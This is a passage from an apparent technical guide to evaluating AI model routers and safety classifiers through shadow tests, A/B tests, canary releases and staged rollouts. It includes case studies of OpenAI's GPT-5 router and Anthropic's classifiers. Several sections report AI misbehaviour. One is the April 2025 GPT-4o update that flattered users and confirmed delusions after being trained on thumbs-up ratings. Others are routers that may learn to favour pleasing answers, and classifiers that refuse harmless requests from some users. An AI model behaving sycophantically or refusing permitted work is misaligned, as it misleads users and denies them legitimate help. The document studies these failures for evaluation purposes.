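| Current model's answer better | 17 | 11.9% |

With 143 responses, the 95% interval for 88.1% is roughly 83% to 93%. That range accounts only for sampling error and assumes the responses are independent. If several came from the same conversation, the true range is wider.

Most of the 88.1% are ties. By the same definition, the current model matched or beat the router on 90.2% of responses, so reporting only one of these figures would make that side look better. Without the ties, the router won 14 of 31 comparisons, or 45%. Across all comparisons, the current model won 2.1 percentage points more often than the router, with a 95% interval from 9.7 points in the current model's favour to 5.5 points in the router's.

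As Lo argues, ties still matter to a buyer because a cheaper answer of equal quality is a gain. This holds only if the judge can recognise differences in quality. A judge that could not tell good answers from bad might call every pair a tie and give the router 100%. Two wrong answers can also tie. LiteLLM's documentation notes this problem and describes optional grades from 1 to 5, which let an operator separate ties between good answers from ties between poor ones.

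Lo recommends a mid-priced judge because it "only has to compare two answers". Comparison is easy when one answer ignores the question, but when two confident answers disagree about the law on rental deposits, the judge needs to know that law. The default judge, Claude Sonnet 5, is also one of the models in Lo's example router, so it may compare its own answer with another model's. People can check the judge by comparing a sample of the same pairs themselves, especially the ties on hard requests.

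The result also comes from a single access key on LiteLLM's own gateway. It can support a decision about that application, but a company with different users would need to run its own test.

### The alternative behind a 51% saving

LiteLLM also advertises a 51% cost saving, but this figure comes from a customer's traffic, not from the shadow test. In *51% Cost Savings Reported From a Live Production Deployment*, Lo reports that the customer spent $11,736 on 272,876 requests between April and August 2026. Lo calculates that sending them all to the flagship models would have cost $23,985, based on the tokens (pieces of text) each request used and the flagship's rate. Lo describes the result as "a model, not an A/B test".

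The saving therefore depends on the customer having no plan other than to use the flagship for everything. The customer ran three routers, one for each provider's models. The Claude router cost $8,997, and Lo gives list prices for the three Claude models in the example configuration. Sonnet costs 60% as much per token as Opus, the flagship, and Haiku costs 20% as much. If the same ratios apply to cached text, the saving changes as follows:

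| If every request had gone to | Cost | Effect of the router |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $16,948 | 47% cheaper |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $10,169 | 12% cheaper |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $3,390 | 165% more expensive |

A customer that already used Sonnet for most work would have saved far less than the headline suggests.

Lo calls 51% a conservative floor because flagship models usually write more tokens than cheaper ones, but other errors could make the figure too high. If a tenth of the total flagship cost came from follow-ups that users sent only because a cheap model had answered badly, the flagship alone would have cost $21,587, and the saving would fall to 46%. The calculation also keeps the same split between new and cached text, although a service that never switches models can usually reuse more cached text, which costs less. A reverse shadow test, which runs the flagship on a sample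 of requests, would replace the assumption about tokens with a measurement, but it would not show which follow-ups the flagship would have made unnecessary.

### Counting fallbacks before users see them

In the simplest shadow test of a safety router, the router scores each live request and records whether it would have triggered a fallback, without generating a second answer or changing the conversation. The share of requests it flags is the share that a release would immediately affect.

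Anthropic has published such measurements for its classifiers, which block answers rather than reroute requests. In the 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 from users of Claude's free and Pro plans. Anthropic's summary of the paper describes the increase as not statistically significant, meaning the sample could not rule out chance. The effect may still not be negligible, since ten million conversations would include 38,000 extra refusals if the estimate is right.

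The 2026 follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a true shadow test, in which a new system scored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A first stage that needs little compute passed about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries. The share sent to the stronger classifier determines much of the compute the system needs. At these rates, the system would run the stronger classifier on about 55,000 of every million queries and refuse 500.

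Live traffic also showed that two systems with the same flag rate on a public test set can interrupt users at different rates. Anthropic had set two earlier systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On live traffic, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%.

Comparisons between such rates need the same unit and the same baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first figure is an increase in refusals over a set of conversations and the second is a share of individual queries. The follow-up paper's table gives 0.073% for the previous generation, which makes the drop about 32%. The two intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

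Anthropic's post also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all refused queries. The two rates are close only if harmful queries are much rarer than refusals. If 0.01% of queries were harmful and the system refused them all, a fifth of its refusals would be correct.

Two routers can have the same flag rate but miss very different numbers of risky requests. Suppose a million requests include 100 risky ones. One router flags all 100 along with 400 harmless requests, while another flags 500 harmless requests and misses every risky one. Both have a flag rate of 0.05%. Reviewing the flagged requests would expose the second router, but finding the misses in a less extreme case would require labels on unflagged requests, as in the Ash audit. For the same reason, a lower flag rate is not an improvement by itself. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*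 (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing, which is a benefit to users but doesn't measure the share of dangerous requests still caught.

Even when only a small share of requests is affected, most of those requests can come from a few people, as in the example of the two chemists. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models, it estimated that the limits would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Those requests would come mostly from people who do that kind of work, so a shadow test should count affected users as well as affected requests.

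### Who may read the copies

Copied requests can contain medical details, company secrets or a tenant's address, and users did not write them for a test, so operators leave some traffic out. LiteLLM never samples requests whose owners have turned on log redaction. For its simulations of ChatGPT, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying information. It also excluded temporary chats, Enterprise accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attachments, such as the tenant's rental contract.

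These exclusions weaken the main advantage of a shadow test, its use of the real mix of requests. If people turn on redaction for their most sensitive or difficult work, a router could do well in the test and badly on the requests that matter most to them. The operator can at least report what share of traffic the test left out and, where the rules permit, compare simple features of the included and excluded requests, such as length and language.

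Automatic scoring reduces how much people need to read, but someone still has to check whether the flags are right. According to Anthropic's help pages, staff cannot read retained conversations by default, and human review goes through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags the content. Under such a rule, reviewers would not read most of the conversations that the scoring wrongly left unflagged.

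Some business customers do not allow the provider to keep their requests. Anthropic at first required 30 days of retention for Fable 5, but dropped the requirement in September 2026 after businesses objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic is introducing an option to keep monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a system that sends it a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts or responses. Under such an arrangement, a provider could count flags, but the customer's staff might have to judge whether the flags were correct.

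Outside researchers generally cannot see a company's real conversations, so they cannot repeat its tests. OpenAI tried 100,000 WildChat conversations as a public substitute. Predictions of live behaviour from this public data were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Public conversations can therefore provide a rough check on a company's claims about a model, but an error of that size could easily hide a small difference between two routers.

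## A/B tests and staged releases on live users

An A/B test gives live users the new router's answers, so it can measure whether they ask again, complain or come back next week. Because users are randomly assigned to the old or new router, the two groups should otherwise be alike, even in ways that nobody recorded. Random assignment also means that the analyst doesn't need to know everything that influenced both the router's choice and the outcome, as they would when working from old logs.

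Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) give an example of how comparisons without randomisation mislead in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*. Users of Microsoft's Office 365 who saw more error messages and crashes were less likely to cancel their subscriptions, because heavy users ran into more errors and also cancelled less often. Router logs could contain the same pattern, because people who use a chatbot for demanding work would get the reasoning model more often and might return more often whichever model answered.

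Kohavi and Longbotham also report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested on its experimentation platform improved the measures they targeted. A team's confidence in its new router is therefore weak evidence that users will benefit.

### Assigning requests, conversations or users

Randomising individual requests yields the most data, and differences between users largely cancel out because each user contributes to both groups. But one router may handle a question and the other its follow-up. If the old router's model doesn't ask a tenant when the lease ended, the new router's model has to answer the next message without that date. This design also can't show whether the new router makes people return more often, since everyone has used both.

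Randomising by conversation keeps each conversation with one router, which suits outcomes that appear within the conversation, such as whether the user repeats a question. However, a user whose last conversation went badly may approach the next one differently, so one router can still affect the other's results.

Most experiments randomise by user, which gives each person a consistent service and lets analysts measure return visits. On sites without a login, a "user" is often a browser cookie, so someone who deletes it or changes device may end up in the other group. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* notes that a business customer's administrators may insist on the same service for all staff, in which case the operator has to randomise whole companies.

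Larger units leave fewer independent observations. If each user sends $m$ messages and the outcomes of two messages from the same user have a correlation of $\rho$, a test that randomises users needs more messages by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 messages per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. A test that would need 40,000 independent messages in each group needs 116,000, or 5,800 users. An analyst who treated every message as independent would report a margin of error that was too small.

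The operator can check the assignment software with an A/A test, which gives both groups the same router. About 5% of these tests should show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. A much higher share means the assignment or the analysis is faulty.

### Main metrics and guardrails

The operator should choose the main metric before the test. Otherwise it could look through dozens of measures afterwards and pick one that improved. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend a metric that moves within about two weeks and predicts long-term success. This rules out the number of queries for a search engine, which rises when results get worse because people have to search again. Messages per user would make a bad router look good for the same reason. Return visits are a better measure for a search engine, and they later became an issue for ChatGPT's router.

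A router designed to save money can be acceptable without improving the answers, as long as it doesn't make them much worse. The operator can set the largest acceptable loss in advance and release the router only if the confidence interval excludes anything larger. Suppose both routers succeed on 50% of requests in a test with 1,000 independent requests in each group. The measured difference is zero, but the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, so the new router could still be four points worse. With 40,000 requests in each group, the margin is about 0.7 points.

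A guardrail metric must not worsen, even if the main metric improves. When Microsoft's search engine Bing added extra links to advertisements, revenue rose but pages loaded more slowly and measures of user engagement fell. Bing then showed fewer advertisements per search, which left users no worse off and still raised revenue by tens of millions of dollars a year. For a router, guardrails could include delays, failed requests, complaints and the share of unsafe answers.

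Adding guardrails also adds false alarms. With 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% false positive rate, 64% of tests of a harmless router will raise at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold reduces these alarms but makes real harm easier to miss. Repeating the test is safer when the metric matters and there is time to do so.

Johnson and Lee (2026), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing*, tested routing on synthetic requests, with no live users. They randomly assigned the requests to three small or large language models, which sorted them by type of task, or to a control with no routing. Under pass marks set in advance, a model had to sort at least 85% of requests correctly and take no more than two seconds on 95% of them. No model passed. DeepSeek-V3 was the most accurate at 83.0%, but its 95th-percentile delay was 2.3 seconds. Qwen-2.5-3B, which can run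 on the operator's own hardware, was typically faster but sorted only 79.3% of requests correctly.

Each group had 400 requests but only 60 different test cases, so Johnson and Lee treat the effective sample size for accuracy as 60. That gives DeepSeek-V3's score a margin of error of about 9.5 points, compared with 3.7 for 400 independent cases. The model's true accuracy could be well above the pass mark. The experiment also did not test whether a correct label led to a better answer.

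### Sample size and duration

For a metric that is a rate, such as the share of requests answered correctly, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

independent observations, where $p$ is the current rate and $\delta$ is the smallest change worth detecting. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting such a change at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is a rounded value of $2(1.96+0.84)^2$, which combines those two requirements.

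If the old router succeeds on 50% of requests, detecting a change of one percentage point takes 40,000 observations in each group, and detecting half a point takes 160,000. Rare outcomes need many more observations. For example, detecting a fall in unsafe answers from 0.05% to 0.04% takes 800,000 in each group, even though the rate has dropped by a fifth.

A test that is too small usually misses a real effect, and it exaggerates the effect when it does find one. With 5,000 observations in each group and a success rate of 50%, a difference must be about two points to be significant. If the true gain is one point, the test will detect it only about 17% of the time, and when it does, the reported gain will be at least roughly double the true one. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) discusses a published A/B test in which rounding the corners of buttons appeared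 to raise clicks by 55%. Tests with much greater statistical power suggested little or no effect.

Even a service that can collect enough requests in an hour should run the test for at least a week, because people ask different things on Mondays than on Saturdays. Several weeks are better if users need time to adapt. They may enjoy a new style of answer at first and tire of it later, or discover after a few days that adding "think hard" to a prompt gets them the better model. According to Kohavi and Longbotham, running a test longer makes click-through rates more precise, but not sessions per user.

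If a router keeps learning during the test, the result will be an average over its successive versions. Freezing both routers avoids this. An operator that wants to release a router that keeps learning can instead let each router learn only from its own group, although a router in a small test will learn from less data than it would after release.

### Checking the results before the end

People running a test want to check the results every day and stop once the difference is significant, but each check adds another chance of a false positive. If an analyst checks at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, a 5% false positive rate becomes about 14%. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) found in *Always Valid Inference* that continuous checking can more than double the false positive rate by 10,000 observations. With unlimited time, the rate reaches 100%.

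Johari and colleagues use a test that allows checking at any time. After each observation, it compares how well the data fit a range of possible effects with how well they fit no effect:

$$\Lambda_n = \int \frac{f_\theta(\text{data})}{f_0(\text{data})}\,dH(\theta)$$

The numerator is the probability of the data if the effect is $\theta$, the denominator is the probability of the same data if there is no effect, and $H$ gives a weight to each possible effect. The ratio $\Lambda_n$ starts at one. If the routers do not differ, it behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. Such a gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Stopping when $\Lambda_n$ reaches 20 therefore keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%, no matter how often anyone checks the results.

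*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey experiments in which all effects were zero and checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Repeated use of an ordinary test severely inflated the false positive rate, while a method designed for continuous checking kept it below 5%.

Another option is to schedule a few checks in advance and require stronger evidence at the early ones, as Johnson and Lee planned. For a router, it makes sense to stop early for harm but not for success. Ending a test on Tuesday because answers look better would leave out the weekend and probably overestimate the gain, since tests stopped for success tend to end when random variation has inflated the new router's results.

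### Analysing only the disagreements

As with replay, two routers that send a request to the same model should produce the same outcome, apart from chance. If they agree on 95% of requests, those requests add noise to a comparison of all traffic and make a useful difference on the other 5% hard to detect. For example, if the new router raises success from 50% to 60% on that 5%, the gain across all traffic is only half a percentage point.

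| | Difference to detect | Requests analysed per group | Live requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routers disagree on every request | 10 points | 400 | 400 |
| Routers disagree on 5%, all requests analysed | 0.5 points | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Routers disagree on 5%, only those analysed | 10 points | 400 | 8,000 |

If two routers disagree on 5% of requests and switching routers gains 10 points on those requests, comparing all traffic takes 400 times as many live requests as testing routers that always disagree. Analysing only the disagreements takes 20 times as many. Multiplying the 10 points by 5% gives the gain for the whole service, 0.5 points. *Zero to Hero* (2021) calls this method trigger-dilute analysis.

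The operator has to record what both routers would choose for every request in both groups. Microsoft calls this counterfactual logging and gives the example of a test of weather forecasts in Bing's results. The first analysis found no effect because most users never searched for the weather. Bing had to record when it would have shown a forecast to people in the control group, so that they could be compared with the people who saw one.

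This logging can also cause problems. If running both routers adds half a second to every request, both groups experience the same delay, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. Microsoft News once had a similar problem when a configuration error removed the search box from both groups' pages. The team noticed only when it compared both groups with users outside the experiment.

The analysis is valid only if users get the same experience from both routers when the routers agree. A new router that takes longer to choose a model delays all requests, including those on which the two agree, so the operator has to measure that delay on all traffic.

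The router must also not affect which requests enter the analysis. If the new router gives better first answers, its users may send fewer follow-ups. If the routers often disagree about follow-ups, the new router's group will then have fewer disagreements, and those that remain may be unusually difficult. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018) describes this kind of problem at LinkedIn, which was testing ways of recommending jobs to members who were not actively looking for one. A better method led some members to view more jobs, so LinkedIn's software reclassified them as active and dropped them from the test.

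About 10% of LinkedIn's experiments that analysed only affected users used to have this kind of bias. Chen and colleagues check for it by comparing group sizes. If an evenly split test has 5,300 disagreements under the old router and 5,000 under the new one, chance would produce an imbalance this large only about 0.3% of the time, assuming requests are independent. The analyst should find the cause before trusting the result.

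When the test randomises users, the analyst can avoid the problem by including each user from the first message on which the routers disagree onwards. Until then, both routers have made the same choices, so the assignment can't have affected who enters the analysis. This saves less traffic, though. If the routers disagree on 5% of messages and disagreements are independent, a user who sends 20 messages has a 64% chance of at least one, so the analysis excludes only about a third of such users.

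The users included in the analysis may also differ from users in general. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) gives an example in which a change affects 10% of one group and 50% of a second group that is twice as large. Among affected users, the second group is therefore ten times as large as the first. The analysis still measures this release correctly, but the result would need to be reweighted for a market with a different mix of users.

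### When both groups share the same servers

Analysing disagreements also assumes that one user's assignment does not affect anyone else. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) states that the outcomes of people outside the analysis must not depend on who got the treatment. Shared servers can violate this condition. In the simple queueing model used for shadow tests, the average time to complete a request is $1/(1-\text{load})$, where one unit is the time a request takes on an idle server. Suppose the servers are 80% busy, so a request takes five units, and the new router creates 20% more work for the traffic it handles, for example by sometimes calling a second model to check an answer.

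| Share of traffic on the new router | Server load | Average time, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 5.0 |
| 5% | 80.8% | 5.2 |
| 25% | 84.0% | 6.3 |
| 50% | 88.0% | 8.3 |
| All | 96.0% | 25.0 |

In a 5% test, requests from both groups wait in the same queue, so the measured difference in delay is zero, even though a full release would make every request five times slower. More users would not correct the error, because both groups would still share the same delay. Even a 50% test gives little warning of what happens between 50% and full release.

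*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) defines the total treatment effect, the quantity an operator needs, as the average outcome when everyone has the new system minus the average when everyone has the old one. In a laboratory test, programs that used two network connections received data twice as fast as those that used one, but when all the programs used two, none was faster than when they all used one.

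The error can also reverse a result. Netflix lowered the data rate of its videos during the COVID-19 pandemic, and congestion fell in some networks. When Spang and colleagues later tested the change on part of the traffic in a congested network, the users with lower data rates appeared to get 5% lower throughput and 5% longer delays. The change reduced congestion, but the other group benefited too.

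Test groups can also influence each other through shared software. Microsoft warns that if the treatment and control groups share a machine-learning model that continues to train, the control group benefits from what the model learns from the treatment group. This risk applies to any router that learns from users, as GPT-5's did.

An operator can give each group its own servers, with capacity in proportion to its traffic. The new router's servers then run at 96% load, as they would after a full release. A small pool of servers usually has longer queues than a large one at the same load, so this test may overstate the delay.

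A switchback test runs the whole service on one router at a time, switching between the two in random order, so the servers carry the new router's full load whenever it is on. Spang and colleagues used their Netflix data to simulate this design and a gradual release that compared results at different shares of traffic, and both substantially reduced the error.

The main weakness of a switchback test is carry-over, the effect of one period on the next. Suppose a request takes one second on an idle server. After the service switches to the new router, the queue may need most of an hour to reach its new average length, so a ten-minute period would understate the new router's delay. When the service switches back, the old router starts with the backlog left by the new one.

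Discarding the first part of each period reduces carryover from the previous period, but long periods leave few observations. Two weeks of four-hour periods give only 84 observations, no matter how many requests each period contains. Users also remember bad answers long after a queue clears, and their conversations can span several periods. Switchback tests are therefore better for measuring delays and costs than for measuring whether users return.

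### Canary releases

A canary release checks for faults on a small share of traffic, while an A/B test estimates how much better or worse the new router is. The two can use the same software. During a canary release, Netflix randomly assigns some traffic to the new version and some to a copy of the old one. But a canary may last only long enough to detect crashes or slow responses, and an A/B test has to run long enough to measure how users react.

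Suppose a service gets a million requests an hour and sends 1% of them to the new router. If a software fault raises the failure rate from 0.5% to 2%, about 200 of the 10,000 requests will fail in the first hour instead of 50, which engineers should easily notice. If the new router instead lowers the share of correct answers from 50% to 49%, the service needs 40,000 graded answers in each group to detect the drop, and engineers can't tell from server logs which answers are wrong. Anthropic used canary groups in 2025 and still released faults that made some of Claude's answers worse.

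Average delay is a poor measure for a canary. If the old router takes four seconds on every request, and the new one takes three seconds on 95% of requests and 23 seconds on the rest, both average four seconds. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) therefore compares the whole distribution of delays at Netflix. Its method lets engineers check the results continuously without raising the false positive rate, and a second rule ends the test when any remaining difference is too small to matter.

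If performance gets worse, the operator halts the release and restores the old version, as described in *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022). If nothing goes wrong, the operator extends the release in stages. Microsoft often starts with its own staff or volunteer testers, then moves to 1%, 5% and 10% of general users. Staff can find obvious faults, but their reactions may not predict those of other users.

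Combining results from different stages can reverse them. Suppose the new router gets 1% of a million requests on a weekday and 50% of a million requests on a weekend day.

| | Old router | New router |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday success | 80% | 81% |
| Weekend success | 70% | 71% |
| Both days combined | 76.6% | 71.2% |

The new router is better on both days but appears 5.4 points worse overall because nearly all of its requests came on the weekend. The analyst should compare the routers within each stage and then average the differences. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend an even split between the groups after the early checks, because it gives the most precise comparison.

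### Harms too rare for the test

A test can miss a rare harm. If a harm has probability $r$ in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on $r$ of about $3/n$. Ten thousand conversations without the harm are therefore still consistent with a rate of 0.03%, or 300 per million. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, an operator needs about 300,000 conversations without the harm.

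Those limits assume that reviewers notice every harmful event. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 0.06%. Small tests may also include few of the people most at risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, so a test group of 10,000 would include about 15 such users in a week.

Guardrail metrics often fail to detect increases in rare harms. In a test with 40,000 conversations per group, a harm that occurs in 0.05% of conversations would appear about 20 times under the old router. If the new router raised the rate by half, the harm would appear about 30 times, and the test would miss the increase roughly 70% of the time. A finding of "no significant increase" in a guardrail metric is therefore hard to interpret unless the operator also reports how large an increase the test could have missed.

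### Withholding a safeguard

An A/B test of a safety router raises the same difficulty as randomised logging, because it would leave some people in apparent distress with the original model. The argument for running one anyway is that the router may not help, and an abrupt switch to a colder model could make a distressed person stop talking. Without a control group, the company might never find out that the router protects nobody. The control group also gets the same service that everyone had before the test.

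The objection is that once the company has a safeguard it believes in, the old service is no longer an acceptable standard. Medical researchers generally randomise patients only when there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. The patients also consent, and an independent board usually monitors the trial for harm. A chatbot user in crisis may not know that a test is taking place. The company might also claim to be uncertain when it is really delaying because of the cost of running the safer model.

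The case for a control group depends on the outcome being measured. Suppose the original model answers 80% of risky messages safely and the receiving model 95%. Detecting that difference takes about 114 messages per group, but both models can answer labelled conversations offline, so no user has to be denied the switch. A control group is needed to find out whether the switch changes what people do afterwards. Severe outcomes, however, are so rare that a small test would expose people to a possible risk without showing whether the switch affects those outcomes.

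In a staggered release, every user gets the safeguard, but at a randomly assigned time. If the operator adds a random tenth of users each day, half have it on the fifth day, and analysts can compare them with the half still waiting. The last group waits nine days longer than the first. Staggering is easiest to justify when the operator could not have released the safeguard to everyone at once, for example because there were too few servers. It can't measure effects that take months to appear, because by then everyone has the safeguard.

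The operator can also randomise only borderline cases. The router always switches conversations with a high risk score, never switches those with a low one, and switches a random half of those in between. With 1,000 borderline conversations in each group and a safe-answer rate of 80%, the test could detect a change of about five percentage points. It does not need a statistical correction for differences in risk score, as a comparison of requests on either side of a fixed threshold would. But it measures the benefit only for borderline conversations, and even high or low scores can be wrong.

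Another design gives a random group a more sensitive safeguard while everyone else keeps the current one. Nobody loses existing protection, but the objection still applies if the company already has good reason to think the more sensitive version is better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, after good results in offline and A/B tests, but withdrew it within days. The update changed the model, not a router. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests and the decision, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds accounts from current and former employees.

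OpenAI trained the update with several reward signals, which score possible answers and make the model more likely to write the higher-scoring ones. One new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

OpenAI engineers made many versions and kept a handful that did well on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then gave these to a small number of users in A/B tests, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily.

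OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk with each new model and judge whether it behaves well, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers thought the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI reports that they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts could both be true if that discussion never became part of the formal review, but the employees' account suggests a clearer warning.

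OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems. The update had positive results, but a few experts had doubts about it. OpenAI released it because users in the test had liked it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised them extravagantly. When one asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

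In *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) argues that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI accepted much of this criticism and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release even when A/B results are good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to try some updates first with volunteers who give direct feedback.

The A/B test may well have measured users' reactions correctly, but it did not measure whether the model was telling them the truth. A larger test would only have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the new version. OpenAI explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. But users also returned more often, which usually indicates a good service and counted in the update's favour. For someone who returns for flattery or to have a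 delusion confirmed, the extra visits may be part of the harm.

The ratings had another weakness as evidence: OpenAI had used the same kind of feedback to train the model. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings tends to do well in a test that counts them.

An A/B test also shows only how a new version differs from the control, so it can miss a fault that both share. GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was itself too sycophantic, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged when he criticised "the last couple of" updates. An equally sycophantic new version would have passed any comparison with GG. To find a shared fault, testers have to score the answers against a fixed standard.

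A router can't make a model more sycophantic, but it can change how often users are sent to a sycophantic one, even when each model has passed its own tests. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 router partly on which answers users preferred and when they switched models, so it could have learned to favour answers that people like over answers that are good for them. An operator can often undo a bad routing policy by restoring the old one.

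Suppose one model flatters users in 2% of personal conversations and another does so in 10%. If a new router raises the second model's share of those conversations from 20% to 70%, the overall rate of flattery rises from 3.6% to 7.6%. An operator who runs an A/B test based on ratings and return visits might count the change as a success. Grading about 515 random personal conversations from each group for flattery would give the operator an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

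## General-purpose routing in use: the GPT-5 router and Claude's misrouted requests

When users complain that a service has got worse, the operator has to find out whether the cause is a policy error or an implementation fault. A policy error is a routing rule that gives worse results than an alternative even when the software follows it exactly. An implementation fault is a failure of the software to follow the rule. Replay can reveal a policy error, but it will usually miss an implementation fault because it never sends requests through the live system.

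According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), on 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time its reasoning model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, spent on answers at the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The update also accidentally reduced reasoning time at the Extended setting, which OpenAI did not restore until 4 February. Whether the deliberate reductions were errors depends on how much users value speed, but the accidental one was a fault regardless. OpenAI could have caught it by running the same prompts at every setting before and after the update and checking whether the amount of reasoning at Extended had changed.

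### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The next day, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Sam Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of service for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, users had been posting examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in mathematics and geography, and some queries had not reached the reasoning model.

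This was an implementation fault. Neither model had gotten worse since the day before, so testing each one separately would not have revealed the fault. But a user with a hard question could get a much worse answer from the fast model, as the two models' HealthBench scores show.

Counting the requests sent to each model would have quickly revealed a complete router failure. If a working router sends 7% of requests to the reasoning model, the chance that 100 independent requests all go to the fast model is less than one in 1,000. A shadow test before launch could have estimated the expected share. OpenAI could also have regularly sent test prompts containing "think hard about this" and raised an alarm when the fast model answered them.

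In his post, Altman doesn't say why the switcher broke or how many requests the failure affected. Traffic from developers had about doubled in 24 hours, but he doesn't link this to the failure. If heavy load was the cause, a small canary release could have missed the fault, which would have appeared only at full scale.

Altman also announced a change to the router's decision boundary, which separates requests that go to the fast model from those that go to the reasoning model. He said the change should help users get the right model more often, but gave no figures for how often the router had picked the wrong one under the old boundary. OpenAI could have tested the change by having both models answer the requests that the router would send to a different model under the new boundary.

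In the same post, Altman promised to double GPT-5 usage limits for Plus subscribers, let them use GPT-4o again, show which model was answering, and make it easier to request reasoning manually. If users were happier a week later, the repair, the new boundary, or any of these other changes could have been the reason.

### More reasoning, then less

Shortly after the launch, Altman said that the router had increased the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* repeats these figures but does not specify whether they are shares of users or of messages. The difference could be large. If 100 people send ten messages each, and seven of those people reach the reasoning model once, it has served 7% of users but only 0.7% of messages.

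The figures also don't isolate the router's effect. OpenAI had replaced the models at the same time, and people trying a new product may ask harder questions than usual. The Decoder reported that paying users at first had much smaller allowances for reasoning, which OpenAI later raised to 3,000 messages a week. Giving a random group of users the same new models without automatic switching would have shown how much of the increase came from the router. That test would still measure only how much people used reasoning, not whether their answers were better.

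On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, its low-cost plan. They now got the fast model by default and had to select reasoning themselves. There are three accounts of why:

- An unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of people who used ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer.
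- OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. In its release note, it said the change would "maximize choice".
- Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* notes that the change also saves OpenAI money.

All three could be true, but OpenAI does not appear to have published an experiment that supports the claim about daily use or the claim about preference. The saving is easier to estimate. If a fast answer costs one cent and a reasoning answer costs six, raising the share of messages that get reasoning from 1% to 7% raises the average cost from 1.05 to 1.35 cents, or 29%.

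OpenAI had enough users to test the effect on daily use. Suppose 7% of free users reach the reasoning model on a given day, and the wait lowers their chance of returning the next day from 60% to 57%. Across all free users, the return rate falls by 0.21 percentage points. An A/B test would need about 870,000 users in each group to detect this, a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of people the rollback affected. Comparing August with December would not work, because holidays, school terms and competing products could easily hide an effect this small.

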